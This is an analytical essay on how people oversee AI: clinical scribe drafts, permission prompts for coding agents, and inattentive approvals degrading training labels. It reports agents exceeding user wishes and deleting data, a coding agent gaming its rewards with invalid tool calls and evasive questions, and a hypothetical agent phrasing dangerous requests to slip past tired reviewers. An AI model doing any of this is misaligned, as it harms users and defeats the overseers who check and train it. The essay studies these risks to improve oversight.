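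*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the same centre about why they made such changes. Seventeen mentioned correcting errors. One draft had recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own, and another had included a conversation about someone else's chemotherapy, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss. Twenty-five talked about billing codes and legal protection. The interviewers had shown the clinicians examples of typical edits, including changes to how certain a diagnosis sounded, so the counts partly reflect those examples.

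Billing still seems to lengthen notes, even after the 2021 rule change and with a scribe drafting them. An oncology clinician described adding every detail of a consent discussion because the bill required it. Another listed the options that doctor and patient had rejected, because the time spent discussing them justified the payment. The 2021 rule removed one financial reason to lengthen a note but created another by letting doctors charge for time. These additions may be true, but they still take work, and clinicians can't rely on the scribe to pick out the ones the insurer wants.

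### Whether checking fades with practice

A doctor who has signed 300 good drafts may read the next one less carefully. Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals watch for this by tracking how many drafts doctors edit heavily and how many they leave untouched. Their pilot lasted only two months, and they report no trend.

A decline in editing would be hard to interpret in any case. The vendor may have improved the software, or doctors may have learned to speak more clearly for it. In this invented example, a doctor corrects 24 of 100 drafts in her first month and 12 of 100 six months later:

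| | Drafts with an error | Drafts corrected | Errors signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Six months later, if the software improved | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Six months later, if the doctor stopped reading closely | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The hospital's editing data would be the same in both cases, although the doctor signs six times as many errors in one as in the other. To tell the cases apart, someone has to compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits and count the remaining errors. AI scribes make this much easier than it was for the researchers who hid recorders on actors, if the hospital keeps the audio and patients agree.

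The question will matter more as doctors use scribes for more of their notes. In the emergency departments, the typical user had a scribe draft 16% of her notes during the main study. About a year after the launch, Kashiouris and colleagues found that 77% of active users relied on the scribe for more than 40% of their notes.

### From writing to review

AI scribes remove some of the documentation burden, but they turn much of the rest into review. In everyday use they save roughly a quarter of an hour of documentation time a day, less than the two-thirds reduction seen in simulations. Review is also easier to skip than writing, because a doctor who runs out of time can sign an unchecked draft that looks complete, whereas an unwritten note is visibly missing. A hospital that introduces scribes may therefore get fewer missing and pasted notes but more notes signed without a check.

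Doctors have a big advantage as reviewers because they were in the room. They can compare a draft with their own memory of the conversation, which typically lasted about five minutes in the emergency departments. The recruiter has not watched her agent work, so if software drafts her incident note, she has to check it against the machine log. An honest check could take nearly as long as writing the note herself.

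Having software draft the records would save the recruiter the most time on the typed reasons for approvals, but it would also do the most damage there. If software wrote all 112 reasons and she spent 5 seconds on each instead of 30, her burden would fall from 1.51 to about 1.04. A scribe can draft a visit note because the doctor and patient have said most of its contents aloud, but the recruiter's reason for allowing an action exists only in her head, if she had one at all. The software would have to make up a plausible reason, and the file would then contain 112 well-written explanations of decisions she may never have thought about.

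## How people approve the actions of AI agents

Records of the recruiter's approvals are worth keeping only if she looks at each request before allowing it. Researchers have begun to test whether people do this, mostly with coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. A command can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk, so one careless approval can do serious damage.

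### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester allowed it.

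Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also put the same commands to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) decides in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The announcement gives the number of commands on which testers and classifier disagreed, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
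|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, for a total of 943. The testers were least useful where the classifier needed help, because they refused only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The testers also did worse later in the session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This resembles the decline in Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, but tiredness within a session can explain only a small part of the failure. Even the early rate is below the 20% floor that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have refused about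 179 dangerous commands, and about 874 would still have got through.

Even the decline may not be due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers chose at random when to swap it in. If they did so after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the command at any point. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in each group, so the 5% could be based on a small number of people.

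With 1,053 testers, chance could move the overall figure of 13.6% by only about two points either way. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone who believes that a test environment contains nothing of value might reasonably approve a command that she would refuse on her own laptop. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default on most of its plans. It describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

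The announcement doesn't say how many safe actions the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday work. But it also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems. That is compatible with the later experiment, because people who allow 86% of dangerous commands aren't reviewing carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't make people behave safely, but notes that the classifier would still have missed 11% of the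 commands.

If these had been real sessions, the logs would contain 910 human approvals of clearly dangerous commands. We can't tell how many of those approvals would falsely record a review, since some testers may have read the command and misjudged it. The researchers could have checked by timing each answer or by asking testers afterwards what they had just approved.

### What a 97% approval rate means

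Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the approval rate can't show it, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in separate data on agents that other organisations had built with Anthropic's models. If 2% of prompts deserved a refusal, a reviewer who judged every prompt correctly would still approve 98%.

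In this invented example, two reviewers each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 97% | 18 | 12 |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 97% | 0.6 on average | 29.4 on average |

Only the catch rate distinguishes them, and measuring it requires knowing which actions were dangerous, so the experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

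Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic takes the contrast with the 97% approval rate for individual requests as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The rejections do show that users don't approve everything the software presents. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because she dislikes any one of them. If she objected to 3% of individual steps and examined each step equally carefully whether it appeared alone or in a plan, she would reject 39% of plans with 16 independent steps (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

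Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to work with an agent. The user may want one step done differently, and it is easy to say so before the work begins. People who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't. To show that people review plans better than prompts, researchers would need to plant errors in the plans too.

Approving a plan may reduce the attention people give to the steps that follow. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Relying on the plan saves a lot of reading and works well as long as the agent follows it.

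Users' settings are better evidence that people dislike answering prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that people still see.

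Turning off approval prompts that a user doesn't read makes the log more accurate but gives her no more control over the agent. If she approves 120 prompts without reading them, the log contains 120 misleading approvals that it wouldn't contain if she had turned the prompts off.

### Harm under manual approval

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other level of severity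 tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the software flags. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 sessions in each mode cause serious harm. If the software flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. Different flagging rates could also make the true gap look smaller. Anthropic doesn't report how often the software flagged each kind of session.

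Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on riskier systems. Some of the harmful actions in their sessions may never have produced a prompt, because a standing rule allowed them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, but stronger evidence that agents do serious damage in sessions where a person is supposed to be approving their actions.

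### Why people approve without reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
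- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

The interviewees gave practical reasons. One said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said there were too many requests to review, and a third, who read each one before deciding, called it exhausting. Familiarity made people less careful, and so did working in a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do only limited damage. Because of the sandbox effect, Anthropic's testers may be less careful than people working on real projects.

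Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This selective attention is sensible in principle, and close to how the reviewer in *Queue & AI* handles suspicious drafts. But it depends on people spotting the risky request at first glance, and 86% of Anthropic's testers allowed a command that was supposed to be plainly dangerous.

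The two groups were different people in different situations, so the survey answers could be accurate. They could also overstate how carefully people read what they approve. The army officers whom Wong and Gerras interviewed at first denied ever filing false reports, and few people like to tell a researcher that they approve things unread. Salerno and colleagues also recruited partly through their own contacts and online forums about AI agents, which probably brought in people who think about permissions more than most.

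Other failures begin with the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that misused files. Some described confirmed damage, such as lost documents and wiped drives, and others described weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and reviewed its work. They traced 105 of the 290 partly to the way users reviewed actions. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information to decide. A few reports involved both problems.

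An approval prompt shows the user a command, but she needs to know what the command will do to her files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it allows any code in the script to run. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense chain of instructions that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. It also offered to stop asking about that editing tool in future. A conscientious user could read all of such a prompt and still not know what she was agreeing to, so her approval would accurately record that she had looked but would be poor evidence that the action was acceptable.

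The 105 reports can't show how often careless approval leads to damage, because people post about disasters and not about unread approvals that turned out fine. The researchers also blamed the agent's model in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, with many reports counted more than once, so better reviewing alone would not have prevented most of the trouble. The collection is better at showing how people come to give blanket permission. One user switched off the delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so that its agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

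Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that tested whether people supervise an agent better by setting rules beforehand, when they have time to think, than by deciding in the middle of a task. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules stopped fewer of the agent's overreaching actions than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which left the decision to be made during the task, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

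### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

The practitioners' reasons mostly concern a single busy day, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage builds up over months because of how companies design agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning and requests faster than anyone can read them, and its interface shows its progress instead of the information a person needs to judge its work. Most requests are routine, so the user gets used to deciding quickly and finds it hard to slow down and think carefully when an unusual one arrives. The agent also does the work that used to keep the user's skills fresh.

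In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less ready for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" for their version of this argument.

The argument is that people who supervise agents lose both attention and ability. Anthropic's experiment and the practitioners' accounts support the loss of attention fairly well. For the loss of ability, the paper relies mainly on research into other uses of automation and AI, such as an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and on developers' own descriptions of feeling distant from their code. None of this measures whether people catch fewer errors after a year of supervising agents than they did at the start.

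A tired or bored reviewer should recover after a break or when someone reduces the number of requests, but a reviewer who no longer understands the code will miss the same errors even when rested. A researcher could tell these problems apart by asking experienced supervisors to find planted errors, giving them plenty of time, and repeating the test a year later. If their scores held up, the problem in daily work would be inattention.

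Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that users must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. This is a reasonable account of why the task is difficult, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt, which would require data on experienced users. Another objection is that clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. They answer that users need attention and skill to use an explanation, and that a fluent but wrong one can increase misplaced trust. Zhong and colleagues' examples suggest that some problems do lie in the tools, since even an attentive user can't tell what a script will do if the prompt doesn't show it.

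The proposed remedies include rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and assigning reviews to people who don't benefit from a quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop targets that reward volume alone.

### Twice as much code and no higher share of reversals

One software company instead set a volume target, and the results seem to contradict the pessimists. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

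The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per human reviewer. The last column below is a rough calculation that applies the later shares to the larger total.

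| What happened to a pull request | Share before | Share after | Number after, for every 100 pull requests before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without a comment | 50% | 47% | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 99 |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. This is what one would expect if people have a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading. But reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it silently, since a good small change may need no comment, so the shift is only a warning sign.

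Yet the code did not visibly get worse. Developers reversed more changes, but the number of reversals grew more slowly than the number of pull requests. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change therefore fell slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares did not rise when they adopted AI. In the week or two after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature. If thorough human review had been preventing many serious faults, these numbers should have worsened when the share of pull requests receiving it fell by nearly half.

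One explanation is that software took over the job. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Another is that reversals are a poor measure of reviewing. Before anyone reverses a change, it has to contain a fault, the reviewer has to miss it, and somebody has to notice the fault later and decide to undo the change instead of writing a fix:

share reversed = share faulty × share of faults missed × share of missed faults that lead to a reversal

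Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers miss 40% of the faults, and half of the missed faults lead to a reversal. The company then reverses 2% of its changes. If AI tools halve the share of faulty changes to 5% but hurried reviewers miss 80% of the faults, the company still reverses 2%, even though reviewers now catch only one fault in five instead of three.

The last term in the formula can also change. When fewer people have read the code, fewer may recognise a fault or know which change caused it. AI also makes fixes easier to write, which could make reversals rarer. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reversals and quick follow-up fixes misses many defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems, and that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reversals. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems right. That is still evidence against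 the prediction that less human review will quickly lead to disaster.

A steady reversal rate is almost irrelevant to whether records are accurate, because nobody has a reason to reverse a sound change that a reviewer approved without reading, and the false record of a review stays in the file. How the company handled the unreviewed third matters more. Late in the study, it began sending some pull requests through automated review and approval, so those requests aren't recorded as reviewed by a person. The Sydney hospital, by contrast, kept requiring independent double-checks that its nurses almost never did.

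Review has also thinned at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted work and to 46% for work with no trace of AI. The fall in both groups suggests that reviewers had less time for everything, although some of the work in the second group may contain AI-written code that left no trace. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 77.8% reported that their projects had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

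Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied still scrutinized AI-written code, however. After the target, they wrote about 9% more comments on it than on other code by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size, and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review. Reviewers apparently still adjusted their scrutiny to the work in front of them, even as the total outgrew the time they had.

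### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users may still be overseeing AI agents when they stop answering approval prompts. In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with around 9% for users with much more experience.

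Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method with experience, from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This would be a form of the adaptation that Mitchell and colleagues doubt. Practitioners' answers in Salerno and colleagues' survey also fit Anthropic's interpretation, as 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 73.9% said they manually review its changes.

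Part of the rise in interruptions may come from users turning off approval prompts, though. A user who gets a prompt before each action can correct the agent by refusing, so she has little need to interrupt it. Once she turns the prompts off, she can stop the agent mid-task only by interrupting it. She could therefore interrupt it more often while correcting it less often overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same figures, and stresses that experienced users intervene only slightly more often. They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

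A model attributed 32% of interruptions to missing technical context or corrections, 17% to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to the user having received enough help to carry on alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, so comparing them doesn't necessarily show that individuals change with practice.

Fewer interruptions wouldn't prove that people are neglecting oversight, because a better agent needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Judging whether people are watching well would require a count of the errors they should have stopped, which these data don't include.

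When a user interrupts an agent, the software logs the interruption with no extra work on her part, and it usually means that she was looking at the screen. Hours without an interruption are much harder to interpret, because the log is the same whether she followed the agent closely or was away from her desk.

Watching also comes too late for some actions. Files were permanently lost in 40% of the damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered them. The team built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user sees a list of them and accepts it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user fewer questions. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user would have had to spot the unwanted changes on the list.

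## What inaccurate approvals do to models trained on them

If the recruiter approves a batch of emails without reading it, the harm is usually limited to that batch. But if the agent's developer trains on her approvals, this one can also affect how later versions of the agent behave for all customers.

### From a click to a training signal

The developer first turns each record into a label. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of a method from the coding tool Cursor. If a programmer presses Tab, the software reports that she accepted the suggested code. If she makes some other edit, or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, it reports that she didn't. So if she stops to answer the phone, the software reports that she didn't accept the suggestion, though she may never have read it. A developer could label answers to permission prompts in the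 same way, with "allow" meaning acceptable and "refuse" meaning unacceptable, and could count a thumbs-up as a good mark and a heavy edit as a bad one.

The developer can then train a classifier to predict whether a person would allow an action, or train a reward model. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each reply a score, usually on the assumption that

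chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[score of B − score of A])

The main model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If reviewers wrongly approve one kind of reply often enough for the reward model to learn to score it highly, training makes the main model produce more replies of that kind.

Some developers skip the reward model and use people's reactions directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor does this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts,

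expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when it estimates that the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

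Careless acceptance would change what the model learns. Suppose one kind of suggestion is right 15% of the time. If users accept only the right ones, the expected reward is −0.10, and the model learns not to show that kind of suggestion. If users also accept 15% of the wrong ones without reading them, the acceptance rate rises to about 28% and the expected reward becomes slightly positive, so the model learns to keep showing suggestions that are usually wrong.

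Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. They call the training signal noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data. In one comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

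The agent also learned to exploit gaps in the rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make rewards harder to exploit, since people trying to finish their work will object. That is a good argument about failures that users notice, but if an agent learned to word dangerous requests so that tired reviewers allowed them, nobody would object until something broke. Neither Cursor post mentions permission prompts as a source of reward, so this is a risk of the method and not something the company has reported.

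Salerno and colleagues mention two systems that learn from users' decisions. Hedwig uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input, and the other system predicts a user's data-access choices partly from earlier ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat them as proof that the user wants the same answer in future. One of their interviewees, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

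### 10,000 permission prompts

The example below assumes that 100 of 10,000 permission prompts are dangerous. The catch rates come from Anthropic's paid testers, described in the previous section, and the 3% refusal rate comes from real users of its coding agent. Combining them is a simplification, because the two groups worked in different conditions.

| Catch rate | Dangerous commands in the log as approved | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused |
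|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, early in a session | 83 | 17 | 283 |
| 13.6%, overall | 86 | 14 | 286 |
| 5%, after 50 or more prompts | 95 | 5 | 295 |

At the overall catch rate, about 14 of the 300 refusals concern dangerous commands. The other 286 may be sensible too, since a user might refuse a harmless command that touches the wrong file or that she no longer wants to run. But a developer who treats all 300 refused commands as dangerous will mislabel about 95% of them.

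A classifier that learned to always give the most common answer would allow every command. It would agree with 97% of the log and miss all 100 dangerous commands. The log still contains some useful information, because reviewers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and only 2.9% of the harmless ones, making a refusal almost five times as likely for a dangerous command. A classifier that estimates the chance of a refusal, and blocks anything above 5%, could in principle use that difference. Most of the difference disappears late in a session, when reviewers refuse 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones.

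### Errors that lean one way

More data can overcome random errors, but not a mistake that most reviewers make. Suppose five reviewers independently judge the same dangerous command, and each has a 20% chance of pressing the wrong button. A majority will refuse the command 94% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% with more reviewers. If each reviewer instead has a 13.6% chance of catching the danger, a majority of five will refuse the command only 2% of the time, and adding reviewers brings this figure closer to zero.

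*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this reasoning to reward models. It argues that raters' condition shifts their choices in a consistent direction on certain kinds of request, and that raters who work in similar conditions shift together. As an invented example, suppose rested raters prefer a careful reply to a careless one 70% of the time, and tired raters only 45% of the time. By the formula for RLHF, the careful reply's lead in score falls from 0.85 to −0.20, so a reward model trained on the tired raters' choices ranks the careless reply higher. Collecting more comparisons from tired raters would make that ranking more certain.

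Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyzed when random errors do little harm. They assume two equally large groups of examples that call for opposite answers, with the same chance of a wrong label in each. If the model can easily tell the groups apart and has enough examples, it makes almost no mistakes even when the error rate is not far below one half, though at one half it can only guess. When the groups are harder to tell apart, the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 2 × error rate)², so raising the error rate from 10% to 40% requires at least 16 times as many examples.

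Im and Li also trained three Llama models on real training data after flipping up to half of the labels. As they flipped more labels, accuracy fell sooner on statements about wanting to remove safety precautions than on statements about another trait, for which the models could more easily separate the two kinds of answer. The smallest model did worst on both.

The labels in the invented approval log are wrong for 86% of the dangerous commands, but the log looks safe by that standard because its overall error rate is below 4%. It has 372 misleading labels (86 dangerous commands approved and 286 harmless ones refused) and 99 harmless commands for every dangerous one. Im and Li expect their result to hold, using the average error rate, when some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. A low average is not reassuring here, since a model that allows every command is wrong only 1% of the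 time.

A consistent error isn't always worse than a random one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models that learn from graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Their accuracy on a standard benchmark was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, and between 80.8% and 84.6% with systematic shifts in the labels. A shift that affects all comparisons alike may leave most replies in the right order. Inattention to permission prompts does more damage than such a shift because it hides the difference that the model is supposed to learn.

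Nobody knows exactly how many errors real preference data contain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used public collection, are noisy, while research that Im and Li cite puts the figure at 25–30%. Many of these comparisons have no objectively right answer, so some of the "noise" may be reasonable disagreement.

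### What happens as people keep labelling

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students, all native Setswana speakers, as they labeled 3,565 tweets positive, negative or neutral. The students worked through seven main batches between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of them also began to give the same label to longer runs of tweets, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot.

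Agreement was closely related to how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines, and the researchers suggest that this pressure made the students spread their work over more days. Speed doesn't explain the decline in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to less than 9 by the sixth batch, but most of that speed-up came before agreement fell.

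These results are consistent with tired or distracted labellers, but agreement doesn't show that labels are accurate, since three people who all click "neutral" without reading would agree perfectly. The students may even have reached 0.98 because they sometimes sat together and discussed the tweets, although the study had them label independently. With only three students, one who labelled poorly for a month could also account for much of the change.

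Direct evidence of fatigue in preference labelling is even weaker. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), quality fell by 0.08 an hour among people who only picked the better reply and by 0.03 among those who also recorded their uncertainty. This suggests that a more detailed record need not tire people faster, but each group had only five people.

### Labelling after seeing the machine's answer

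Reviewers usually see an agent's proposal before they form their own view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how seeing a proposal first affects people's labels, in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. Participants tagged the themes in quotes from community conversations, mostly about Covid vaccination in New York. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

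| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the group's tags and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's apparent score against the group's tags (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes tagged "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4 scored higher in the second column because people had adopted its answers, not because it was better at the task. A developer who trained on these labels would therefore partly be training the model on its own output. But the themes are open to interpretation, and some suggestions may have improved people's answers. People who saw suggestions were no more likely to fail simple checks of whether they understood the task.

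The extra time is partly due to an added question about whether the suggestions were helpful. In a study of video labelling, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), suggestions cut the average time from 190 seconds to 146. Whether suggestions save time therefore seems to depend on the task and the interface.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of work in a task with right answers. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. A random half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they called one wrong.

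People in that half flagged fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors but wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. The additional work therefore didn't make the labels worse on average, but a larger share of the mistakes were incorrect figures that people accepted, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

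The recruiter has the same incentive to approve under her employer's original rule, which requires a typed reason only when she refuses and so makes refusing take about a minute longer. Requiring reasons for approvals too would narrow that gap, but she has no time to write them.

Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference to accuracy, but people who favoured AI and automation missed more errors than sceptics did. If an employer picks its keenest AI users to supervise agents, they may approve more of the agents' errors.

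Such a bias is hard to detect if the test data share it. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compares people's labels with both a public dataset's original labels and the consensus of expert radiologists. It points out that if the original labels miss the same cases as the AI, a person who correctly disagrees with the AI gets marked wrong. Similarly, a developer who tests a new classifier against old approvals would count it as wrong for blocking the 86 dangerous commands that reviewers had allowed.

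### Methods that tolerate bad labels

A developer can correct for a lean if she knows how large it is. For approvals, the simplest correction is

share of actions that are dangerous = (refusal rate − false refusal rate) ÷ (catch rate − false refusal rate)

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless actions that reviewers refuse. In the invented log, (3% − 2.89%) ÷ (13.6% − 2.89%) gives the correct result, 1%. But if the developer believes the false refusal rate is 2.5%, she gets 4.5%. The catch rate may also change during a session and between reviewers. She could measure both rates by planting commands whose correct answer she knows. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes using ordinary users' choices as training labels, lists such known-answer tasks among the usual ways to check labellers.

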